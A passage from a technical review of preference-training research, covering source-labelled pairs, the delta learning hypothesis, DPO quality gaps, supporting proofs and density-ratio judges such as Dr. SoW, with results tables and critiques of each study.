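Both figures need some caution. For the search task, the researchers removed badly formatted responses from the larger model but kept them from the smaller one, which probably made the labels look more accurate. They also report that both answers were usually wrong in the pairs the key could not order. That is hard to reconcile with their mathematics benchmark, where Qwen3-4B solved 78.5% of the problems and Qwen3-1.7B solved 68.4%, so both models must have solved at least 46.9% of the same problems. Matching against the key may have been too strict and marked some correct answers as wrong.

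### Quality gaps within reasoning pairs

Even when the answer key cannot rank two solutions, one may be better argued than the other. Lee and colleagues measured such differences on up to 16,500 mathematics problems. They generated solutions with two families of reasoning models, s1 (3 billion to 32 billion parameters) and Nemotron (4 billion to 49 billion). The smallest s1 model always wrote the rejected solution, while the model that wrote the chosen solution varied.

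GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged the scores from five runs. Step coherence measures whether each step follows from the last, and strategy coherence measures whether the overall plan suits the problem. Factuality means using the problem's values and conditions correctly. Precision means correct arithmetic and algebra, and signal-to-noise is lower for solutions full of repetition and digressions. The table shows the chosen solution's average lead.

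| Chosen model | Step coherence | Factuality | Precision | Strategy coherence | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.34 |

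All five gaps widen from the smallest to the largest model in each family, with most of the increase at the smaller sizes. From Nemotron-8B to Nemotron-49B, the gap in step coherence grows by only 0.07 and the gap in precision narrows slightly. Size is also a poor guide across families, since Nemotron-4B leads s1-14B on every quality except signal-to-noise. These gaps are averages over many pairs, so they make it less likely that the weaker source wins often, but they don't show how often it does.

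Lee and colleagues then trained Nemotron-8B on the pairs with DPO. Taking the chosen responses from larger models barely changed the results in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but steadily improved them in science and programming. The researchers attribute this to the widening quality gaps, though the experiment does not rule out that the larger models also passed on other strengths. Even the pairs with the narrowest gap, from s1-7B and s1-3B, improved mathematics results about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

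A separate experiment tested whether the chosen answer has to be correct for the student to improve. The researchers sampled all the solutions from Nemotron-4B, using the same 3,500 problems, and built four sets of pairs, one for each combination of correct and incorrect chosen and rejected solutions. Training on any of the four sets raised the student's mathematics score from about 71.1%, even when an incorrect solution was chosen over a correct one. Correct over incorrect gave the best result, 73.0%, and incorrect over incorrect gave the worst, 71.9%. In science, the two sets with an incorrect rejected solution did slightly better (57.3% and 57.1%) than the two with a correct one (56.7% and 56.6%).

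Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. The experiment is better evidence that much of the signal lies outside the final answer than that it lies in the quality of the reasoning. Training on pairs of correct solutions from the same model also helped, even though such pairs have no obvious order, so part of the gain may have little to do with the labels. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each training run, which alone could account for some of a one- or two-point improvement.

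Their last experiment selected pairs by sample-level delta, the gap in a given quality between the s1-32B and s1-3B solutions. For each quality, they trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap. Training on the top 1,000 improved accuracy on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, the student came within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with all 16,500. Step coherence was the most consistently useful criterion, although 87% of its top 1,000 pairs were also in the top 1,000 for strategy coherence.

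The researchers compared these subsets with the full dataset and the untrained student. A random 5,000 pairs might have done nearly as well, so the result is stronger evidence that many of the pairs were unnecessary than that the judge found the best ones. Selecting the subsets also required a judge to read both solutions to every problem, which removes most of the saving from using source labels.

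## Why training can succeed on weak and partly mislabelled pairs

Source labels are often wrong for individual pairs, and when the chosen model is small, even its better answers may be worse than the student's own. Training on such pairs can still improve the student. Geng and colleagues' explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is good.

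### The two conditions

Let $q(x,y)$ again be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on whatever scale the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are naturally occurring pairs, with $q(x,y_w) > q(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it makes the student worse or at best does nothing.
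2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair makes the student better than the chosen response.

For example, on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 76.0% of the problems, Llama-3.2-3B solved 75.7% and Llama-3.2-1B solved 44.4%. After DPO on pairs with the 3B model's answer as the chosen one and the 1B model's as the rejected one, the Tülu model solved 81.5%.

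The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. Training on some pairs with a better and a worse response may still have no effect or cause harm, so a developer also needs to know how common the useful pairs are.

### Learning from outdated chatbots

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. Geng and colleagues removed all answers written by models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, roughly the rating of Llama-3.2-3B. The best model left was Vicuna-33B, from 2023. They then trained two newer Llama models on the remaining data, called UltraFeedback-Weak, and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks.

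| Student | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the older chatbots did a lot of damage, lowering the larger student's score for following instructions (IFEval) from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO used the same chosen answers but slightly improved both students. GPT-4 had picked the better answer in each pair, so this experiment tests weak responses with judged labels and does not test source labels.

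### Counting bold headings

In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues defined a better response as one with more bold section headings. They had Llama-3.2-3B write responses with an exact number of headings, checked the counts with a script, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per response when the prompt asked for bold sections.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings after training |
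|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 headings | None | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | None | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | None | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the number of headings the model produced, as expected from imitation. DPO training that preferred three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, far beyond anything in the training data, and swapping the labels cut it to 1.1. When both responses in each pair had the same number of headings, the model's count barely changed, so the effect came from the difference within pairs and not from DPO in general.

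This result is the clearest evidence for the second condition. But the student turned nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favoured more headings without indicating how many were enough. DPO would amplify any other consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses in the same way, even one the developer didn't want.

### A model and its smaller sibling

Labelling answers by their source is noisier than labelling them by heading count. To test source labels, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B answer 50,000 prompts with greedy decoding, labelled the larger model's answers as chosen, and trained that model on the pairs. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the model could already produce, and some of the smaller model's answers were presumably better than the larger model's.

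The student's average over the same eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is too small to prove much, even though seven of the eight scores went up. The 1.1-point difference between the two label orders is better evidence, since both runs used the same responses.

### Matching the Tülu 3 data

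Geng and colleagues then tried the method at full scale, training the version of Tülu 3 that had been through SFT but not preference training. For the original Tülu 3 preference data, GPT-4o scored answers from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. For each new dataset, the researchers kept the prompts but took all the answers from two small models of one family and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. After they removed duplicate prompts, each dataset had 264,806 pairs. When the larger model had 3 billion parameters, generating the dataset took about 6% of the computation used for the original.

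| Training pairs | Chosen model's own average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models, mostly stronger | 63.0 |

These are averages over 11 benchmarks. The best small pair did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). The 0.4-point lead comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. On the other ten benchmarks, the two students' averages are nearly identical (66.09 and 66.06).

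The student's average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, and over a third of that gain also came from AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain is still substantial, at about 4.4 points instead of 6.2.

The chosen model, Qwen 2.5 3B, was stronger than the student on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 63.1, while the student started at 31.2 and ended at 42.6, so some of the student's gain could be ordinary learning from better answers. Instruction following is a better example of extrapolation, because the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval even though Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0.

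The researchers read through the pairs and found no single way in which the larger model was always better. In one pair, a girl brings 30 cupcakes to a class with 24 pupils, a teacher and an assistant. The 3B model subtracts 26 and gets the right answer, 4. The 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and gets 6. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail, or explains an answer that the smaller one states in a single word.

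The method also worked with another student, OLMo-2-7B, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when it was trained on its own original preference data. The Tülu student scored 62.4 when trained with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, instead of DPO. Curci and colleagues note that the developers of Olmo 3, a later model family from the Allen Institute, also adopted the approach.

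Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which every source model scored below the student, Qwen3-8B, overall. Training separately on three size-labelled pairs raised the student's average on four reasoning tests from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 and 77.2. The DeepSeek-R1 pair produced the largest gain, even though its labels were right only about two thirds of the time when just one response matched the answer key. *Decomposing the Delta* also reports gains from weak pairs on reasoning tasks.

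Some attempts have failed. Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points after Sun and colleagues trained it on answers from two sizes of ZeroSearch, a search model that learned from simulated search results. They suspect that the two sizes had learned from simulations of different difficulty. The drop could also be due to chance, since scores on that test varied by about three points between random seeds in their other experiments. Curci and colleagues found a more general problem with single-source pairs. A small OLMo model lost 0.1 points on average when trained on them, but gained 4.8 points from judged pairs written by many models.

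### A gap that pointed the wrong way

Geng and colleagues also tested whether their students resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Higher scores are better.

| Training pairs | Chosen model | Rejected model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
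| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | Many models | 79.1 |

The Qwen 2.5 pair, 3B and 1.5B, gave the best results on the 11 benchmarks but the worst on jailbreak resistance. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so labelling by size favours the less resistant model on average. The researchers think this made the student less resistant. It can't be the full explanation, because the student also lost eight points with the Llama pair, in which the larger model is the more resistant one. They suspect that the prompts, which all the datasets share, contribute to the general decline.

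### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the gap affects training. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The gap for each dataset is its generator-level delta on this scale.

The student improved more as the gap widened, up to about 0.55 points, after which a wider gap didn't help. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Data from a pair of small models could match it because both datasets were past that point. One dataset, whose chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, did less well than its gap predicted. That was the only chosen model much weaker than the student.

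Training on two of the datasets, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before. In both cases, the student became less likely to write either the chosen or the rejected responses. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between how much the two responses' log-probabilities change. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 5, the loss improves even though both responses are now less likely.

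Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the student writes, because training then pushes the student away from good answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. A narrow gap alone doesn't explain the damage, since preferring the 32B model's responses over the 14B model's did not lower the score. They do not establish what else makes a difference between two responses useful.

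They also compared DPO with SFT on the chosen answers from each model. SFT helped only when the model writing the answers was stronger than the student, and helped more the stronger it was. DPO gains levelled off once that model was about as good as the student. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. SFT was at some disadvantage because the student had already been trained with SFT on answers from people and strong models.

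### The case for better chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the same Tülu student but argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and the gap between it and the rejected response much less. They scored several answers to each prompt with a reward model so that they could vary one factor while holding the other roughly constant. The table shows the student's AlpacaEval 2 score after training.

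| What changed | What stayed the same | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers | A wide gap | 24.3 | 33.0 |
| Better chosen answers | A narrow gap | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| A wider gap | Better chosen answers | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| A wider gap | Slightly worse chosen answers | 28.4 | 29.2 |

Improving the chosen answers added seven to nine points, and widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers added about one. The two studies may disagree partly because Pan and colleagues' narrow gaps were already wide enough to reach the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. The studies use different scales, so comparing their numbers can't confirm this or rule it out.

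The benefit of better chosen answers also depends on the test. With the wide gap, they added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on GSM8K, so an average over many benchmarks would hide much of the effect. Even the pairs with the poorest chosen answers and a narrow gap raised the student's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 21.3. Weak pairs can therefore help a good deal, but stronger chosen answers may still improve a conversational model further.

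### Size labels against GPT-4o's labels

Geng and colleagues tested the size label by having GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, in which responses from Qwen 2.5 3B are preferred over responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o agreed with the size label on 80.5% of the pairs. They then trained one student on each set of labels. The student trained on size labels averaged 63.4, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9.

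Neither set of labels was better on every benchmark. GPT-4o's labels led to a better score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7), and the size labels led to better scores on MATH (42.6 against 40.6) and AlpacaEval 2. The researchers think the AlpacaEval 2 result is due to length. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 more characters per answer. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, so the extra text counted against that student.

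Changing about a fifth of the labels therefore made little difference on average. This could be because many of the disputed pairs were nearly tied, or because training tolerates that many mistakes. It might tolerate them because the right labels still outnumber the wrong ones. If GPT-4o were always right, 19.5% of the size labels would be wrong. If every pair also had an equal effect on training, the wrong labels would cancel an equal number of right ones, and the remaining 61% of pairs would still move the student in the right direction. Errors may do more harm than this calculation implies, because DPO takes larger steps on pairs that the student already ranks against the label.

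The experiment also limited the judge, GPT-4o, to reordering two answers from fixed models, whereas a judge in the full Tülu 3 procedure can pick the best of several. The result is good evidence that relabelling these pairs was not worth the money. It doesn't show that choosing the larger model's answer is as accurate as using a judge, and the 80.5% agreement may not hold for two models closer in ability.

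### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. For example, a student classifier might correctly label film reviews as positive or negative 80% of the time, while its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. For each review, the student trains to prefer the more accurate teacher's label to the less accurate one's.

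Each review is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and each classifier is a list of $d$ weights, $\theta$. The classifier answers "positive" when the weighted sum $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is zero or more. The proof assumes that some set of weights $\theta^*$ is always right and that the reviews are spread evenly in every direction around zero. A classifier's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its weights and the perfect ones:

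$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

The 80% student is 36° from perfect, the stronger teacher is 54° away and the weaker teacher is 72° away. The cosines of these angles are $\alpha_0 = 0.809$, $\alpha_w = 0.588$ and $\alpha_l = 0.309$.

Write $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the two teachers' labels, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

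and one step on one review moves the student's weights in the direction $(y_w - y_l)\,x$. If the teachers agree, this is zero. A sarcastic review that fools both of them has no effect on the student, whereas copying either teacher would have taught it the mistake. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and more often it is the stronger one.

Averaged over all reviews, the step points along

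$$v = \frac{\theta_w}{\|\theta_w\|} - \frac{\theta_l}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

where dividing by the length $\|\theta\|$ leaves only each teacher's direction. Anything the two directions have in common, including shared errors, cancels in the subtraction. What remains has a positive component towards $\theta^*$, because the stronger teacher points more nearly that way. Training moves the student along the line $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where $\theta_0$ is its starting point and $\lambda$ grows with the amount of training.

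The student improves at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are at right angles to $\theta^*$, so they represent errors. The first term is the useful signal. For these three classifiers it is

$$(0.588 - 0.309)\times(1 - 0.809^2) \approx 0.279 \times 0.345 \approx 0.096$$

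The signal grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. For a 95% student with the same teachers, it is only about 0.007.

The second term is the noise, which does harm when the difference between the teachers points towards mistakes the student already makes. If the errors point in random directions, this term is usually small, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

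### How much the proof promises

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. The result depends heavily on how much the teachers' errors overlap, as two cases with the same accuracies show. Both cases assume many dimensions and student errors unrelated to the teachers' errors. In the first, the teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, while in the second, the weaker teacher makes all of the stronger teacher's mistakes and some more.

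| | Teachers' errors unrelated | Weaker teacher shares all the stronger one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which the teachers disagree | 44% | 10% |
| Stronger teacher right when they disagree | 61% | 100% |
| Student's best accuracy during training | 80.2% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy of $v$ used as a classifier by itself | 57% | 85% |

When the errors are unrelated, the label is wrong in 39% of the pairs that have any effect. The student still improves, but by 0.2 points at most. If it moves about twice as far along the line as it should, it falls back to 80%, and moving further makes it worse. The theorem therefore limits the length of training.

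The case with shared errors is much more favourable because nearly all of the teachers' errors cancel. This is a reason to choose two models that fail in similar ways. A rejected model with mistakes of its own supplies more disagreements, but many of them are mislabelled.

### Where language models break the assumptions

A language model differs from these classifiers in several ways:

- **Two answers.** When two classifiers disagree, one is right. Two language models can give different wrong answers, so a disagreement may teach nothing about correctness.
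- **A shared space.** The student and teachers have the same kind of weights, so subtracting one teacher from the other gives a direction in which the student can move. A Qwen model's weights have no such relation to a Tülu model's.
- **A simpler loss.** The proof leaves out DPO's logistic function and reference model, so every disagreement counts according to $x$ alone. DPO changes the weight of each pair as the student learns.
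- **A perfect rule and evenly spread inputs.** Many prompts have no single best answer, and real prompts cluster around popular subjects.
- **Random errors.** Language models learn from similar text and make many of the same mistakes, so their errors don't point in random directions.

The last difference matters most because it determines whether the noise term is small. Errors that the teachers share still cancel. The harmful errors are those that the stronger teacher shares with the student but not with the weaker teacher. For example, labelling by size would mark as preferred the largest GPT-3 model's claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and training on that label would reinforce the superstition in any student that already tended to repeat it.

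### The same idea in probabilities

Pan and colleagues prove a result that is closer to language models. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the student that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student multiplies its starting probabilities by the ratio between the two sources' probabilities. In logarithms, this has the same form as the earlier line, a starting point plus a multiple of a difference, but the models no longer need to share a set of weights.

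When a question has one right and one wrong answer and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the student's odds of being right by the ratio of the chosen model's odds to the rejected model's. If the student is right 80% of the time, the chosen model 70% and the rejected model 60%, their odds are 4, 2.33 and 1.5 to 1. The trained student's odds are then $4 \times 2.33/1.5 \approx 6.2$ to 1, so it is right 86% of the time, more often than either source model. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is squared, and the student is right 91% of the time. Reversing the labels at $\beta = 1$ lowers its accuracy to 72%.

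Pan and colleagues discuss a different case, in which the student writes the rejected answers. The student's odds then cancel, leaving $4 \times 2.33/4 = 2.33$ to 1, so the student ends up exactly as good as the chosen model, at 70%. They take this as a sign that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve, which is true in that setting. When a third, weaker model writes the rejected answers, the formula allows the student to become better than the chosen model.

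The formula assumes unlimited data and a student that can represent any distribution, so real training only approximates it. Like the ideal reward model's score, the formula reflects differences in the sources' habits as well as their correctness.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, used such a ratio directly to train a larger model, without preference pairs for that model. They compared a small model's probabilities before and after its own preference training, then trained the larger model to change its probabilities in the same proportion. The method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. This ratio is a cleaner contrast than one between models of different sizes, because it contains only what preference training changed in the small model. But in that experiment the small model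 had learned from UltraFeedback, so the signal originally came from GPT-4's judgments.

### Training a student and training a judge

Geng and colleagues trained only students and tested what those students wrote. They did not train a reward model on source labels or check whether a trained student could rank two new answers correctly. Their results are therefore strong evidence for using source labels to train students, but very indirect evidence for using them to train reward models.

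A student can already answer, and the reference model keeps it close to that starting point. It needs only a small change in a direction that is right on average. A reward model usually starts from a language model too, but it has to learn a ranking from the pairs. In the film-review example with unrelated errors, the difference between the teachers improved a student that was already 80% accurate. However, a classifier that had learned only that difference would be right 57% of the time, less often than either teacher.

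An improvement in the student also doesn't prove that the labels were accurate. *Decomposing the Delta* found gains even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. A judge trained on those pairs would have learned to prefer wrong answers, if it learned anything about correctness.

Finally, a judge has to score answers unlike those it trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs labelled by a small one. When the pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the larger Qwen3 model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from the same dataset, but by only 0.52 on another safety dataset. When it trained on a different dataset with a method that encouraged confident predictions, it did 0.39 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's pairs.

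These differences are small, and the labels came from a model that had read both responses. But the differences still show that a judge can look successful on familiar data and lose much of its advantage on other data. Source labels could make this harder to notice, because a judge could score well on held-out pairs from the same two configurations by recognising which model wrote each answer.

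## What a judge trained on source labels learns to score

The third premise fails if a judge learns to recognise authorship instead of quality. A short derivation shows why the usual training loss pushes a reward model towards recognising authorship.

### Deriving the ideal score

Call the chosen model C and the rejected model R. Each writes one answer to a prompt, and the two answers turn out to be $a$ and $b$. Either C wrote $a$ and R wrote $b$, which has probability $p_C(a)\,p_R(b)$, or they did the reverse, which has probability $p_C(b)\,p_R(a)$. The source label always favours whatever C wrote. Among all the pairs made up of these two texts, the share with $a$ as the chosen response is therefore

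$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

A reward model predicts this share as $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, and its loss is lowest when the predictions match the true shares. They match for every pair of texts when

$$r(x,y) = \log p_C(y\mid x) - \log p_R(y\mid x) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ again depends only on the prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for any finite set of responses that both models could write. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, prove a similar result for models that score descriptions of images. Both results assume a reward model that can represent any score.

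The derivation doesn't involve quality, so the score measures authorship. When the same loss is used with human labels, and people choose according to a standard rule, the best score is instead the logarithm of the annotator's implicit preference distribution, according to *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023). With source labels, the score reflects the two models' writing habits rather than an annotator's preferences.

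### A greeting that outweighs the right answer

Suppose C answers a type of question correctly 80% of the time and R 60% of the time. C opens 90% of its answers with "Great question!" and R only 10%, regardless of whether the answer is right. The ideal scores, leaving out the constant, are:

| Answer | C writes it | R writes it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with greeting | 72% | 6% | 2.48 |
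| Wrong, with greeting | 18% | 4% | 1.50 |
| Right, no greeting | 8% | 54% | −1.91 |
| Wrong, no greeting | 2% | 36% | −2.89 |

The judge scores the wrong answer with a greeting 3.4 points higher than the right answer without one. If each model wrote one of those two answers, there is a 97% chance that C wrote the one with the greeting. The scores are therefore a sound guide to authorship, but they rank the wrong answer above the right one on quality.

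Whether the developer notices depends on the test. The next table compares this ideal source-trained judge with a judge that always recognises a right answer. Both pick at random when they can't distinguish two answers.

| Test pairs | Source-trained judge | Perfect judge of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from C and R, marked against the source label | 92% | 60% |
| C wrong and R right, marked for correctness | 19% | 100% |
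| A right and a wrong answer from another model that greets half the time | 75% | 100% |
| A wrong answer with a greeting and a right one without | 0% | 100% |

On new pairs from the same two models, the source-trained judge looks much better than a judge that is always right about which answers are correct. A developer who tested both on held-out training pairs, as is normal practice, would therefore wrongly pick the source-trained judge.

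### When the ratio measures quality

The greeting distorts the ranking only because C and R use it at different rates. If they used it equally often, it would cancel out of the ratio, which would then rank every right answer above every wrong one. When two sources differ only in quality, identifying which source wrote an answer is the same task as identifying the better answer.

Preference training can produce two such sources. Suppose C is made by training R with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. The log ratio of C to R is then the reward that C was trained on, up to a change of scale and a constant for each prompt. This follows from the formula behind DPO, with R as the reference model. A habit that R already had cancels out unless the reward favoured or penalised it. The match is exact only if training reached its optimum, and the ratio keeps the reward's faults,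 so it will overrate flattery if the reward did.

That guarantee doesn't hold for two sizes of one model family, because nobody made the larger model by adjusting the smaller one towards a reward. Both learned to predict similar text and the larger one does it better, so the ratio may be high wherever extra capacity helps with prediction. This could include the next line of a correct calculation, a rare surname or a popular superstition.

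Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, measured the ratio directly for several pairs of models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. The researchers took mathematics answers from untrained students, averaged the log ratio of teacher to student probability over the tokens in each answer, and sorted the answers into ten groups by this average.

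One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was trained from the student's starting model with reinforcement learning. Answers with higher ratios were shorter and more often correct. Training on the signal raised the student's accuracy on competition problems from 20.9% to 37.1%.

Another teacher, Qwen3-4B, supervised Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The answers with the highest ratios were long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's. A ratio can be high for text that neither model normally produces if the weaker model is even less likely to produce it.

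Accuracy still rose in the Qwen3 run, from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the signal had some value. The experiment shows that a stronger model from the same family can give a bad signal, but size may not be the reason, because the smaller Qwen model also had no post-training. Teachers with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters failed similarly.

### Dr. SoW: the ratio as a judge

A developer with access to both models' probabilities can compute the ratio directly instead of training a reward model to approximate it. *Dr. SoW* (short for density ratio of strong over weak; Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a better-aligned model as C and a less-aligned one as R. Because the ratio depends on the text of a response, it can rank two responses from the same model, which a source label can't do.

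The researchers tried 221 pairs of models, 100 from a family of 8-billion-parameter Llama models and 121 from a family of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They measured the gap between the two models in each pair by their scores on Arena-Hard, and the quality of the signal by accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing, when there was almost no gap, and it correlated strongly with the gap, rising as the gap widened.

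The 221 combinations include only 100 independent comparisons. There were 10 Llama models and 11 Mistral models, so the total matches a full grid that pairs each model with itself and with every other model in its family, in both orders. Swapping the two models in a pair flips the sign of every score and turns 70% accuracy into 30%, so the reversed pairs add no new evidence but automatically strengthen the correlation. More importantly for source labels, the models within each family are all the same size and differ only in post-training, so the experiment doesn't test ranking by size.

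The table gives the accuracies for one Mistral-7B line, which consists of a base model, an SFT model and a DPO model.

| Ratio | Chat | ChatHard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over SFT, with added instructions | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |

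In the last row, another model sorts the prompts by subject, and both models in the ratio then receive instructions and examples for that subject. This method scores 82.6%, compared with 80.4% for the best trained reward model of the same class, which started from a different Mistral-7B model, and 85.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The DPO model scored only 50.0% when the researchers asked it to judge the responses in words, so nearly all the useful information came from comparing it with the weaker model.

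The ratio also worked for training. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the one with the highest ratio against another chosen at random. Training on these pairs, with no added instructions, raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 22.3% to 34.6%. ArmoRM, a leading reward model at the time, gave a lower result on that test (30.6%) but a much higher one on AlpacaEval 2 (55.2%, against 39.9% for the ratio).

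Some results conflict with the rule that a wider gap is better. The DPO model is further from the base model than from the SFT model, yet its ratio over the base model is less accurate than its ratio over the SFT model, mostly because it does worse on safety. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama had the highest Arena-Hard score in its family but gave a weaker signal than expected. The researchers suspect that its score comes from heavier supervised fine-tuning rather than better alignment with human preferences.

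The SFT-over-base ratio is the only one in the table that involves no preference training, and it was the weakest. Training on its labels raised the Arena-Hard score only from 22.3% to 23.5%. The better ratios still depend on the preferences already collected to train the DPO model, though they remove the need to collect new labels.

In another experiment, *Dr. SoW* compared models from successive rounds of DPO. The theory seems to favour the ratio of each model to the one just before it, but ratios over the base or SFT model were more accurate. This may be because the log ratio of the last model to the base model is the sum of the log ratios for all the steps between them. It therefore includes what the model learned in every round, while the ratio to the previous model includes only the latest round.

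A ratio between the same model with and without a safety instruction scored 82.3% on safety and between 50% and 58% on everything else. As with prompts used for source labels, the signal captured little beyond the difference the developers had introduced.

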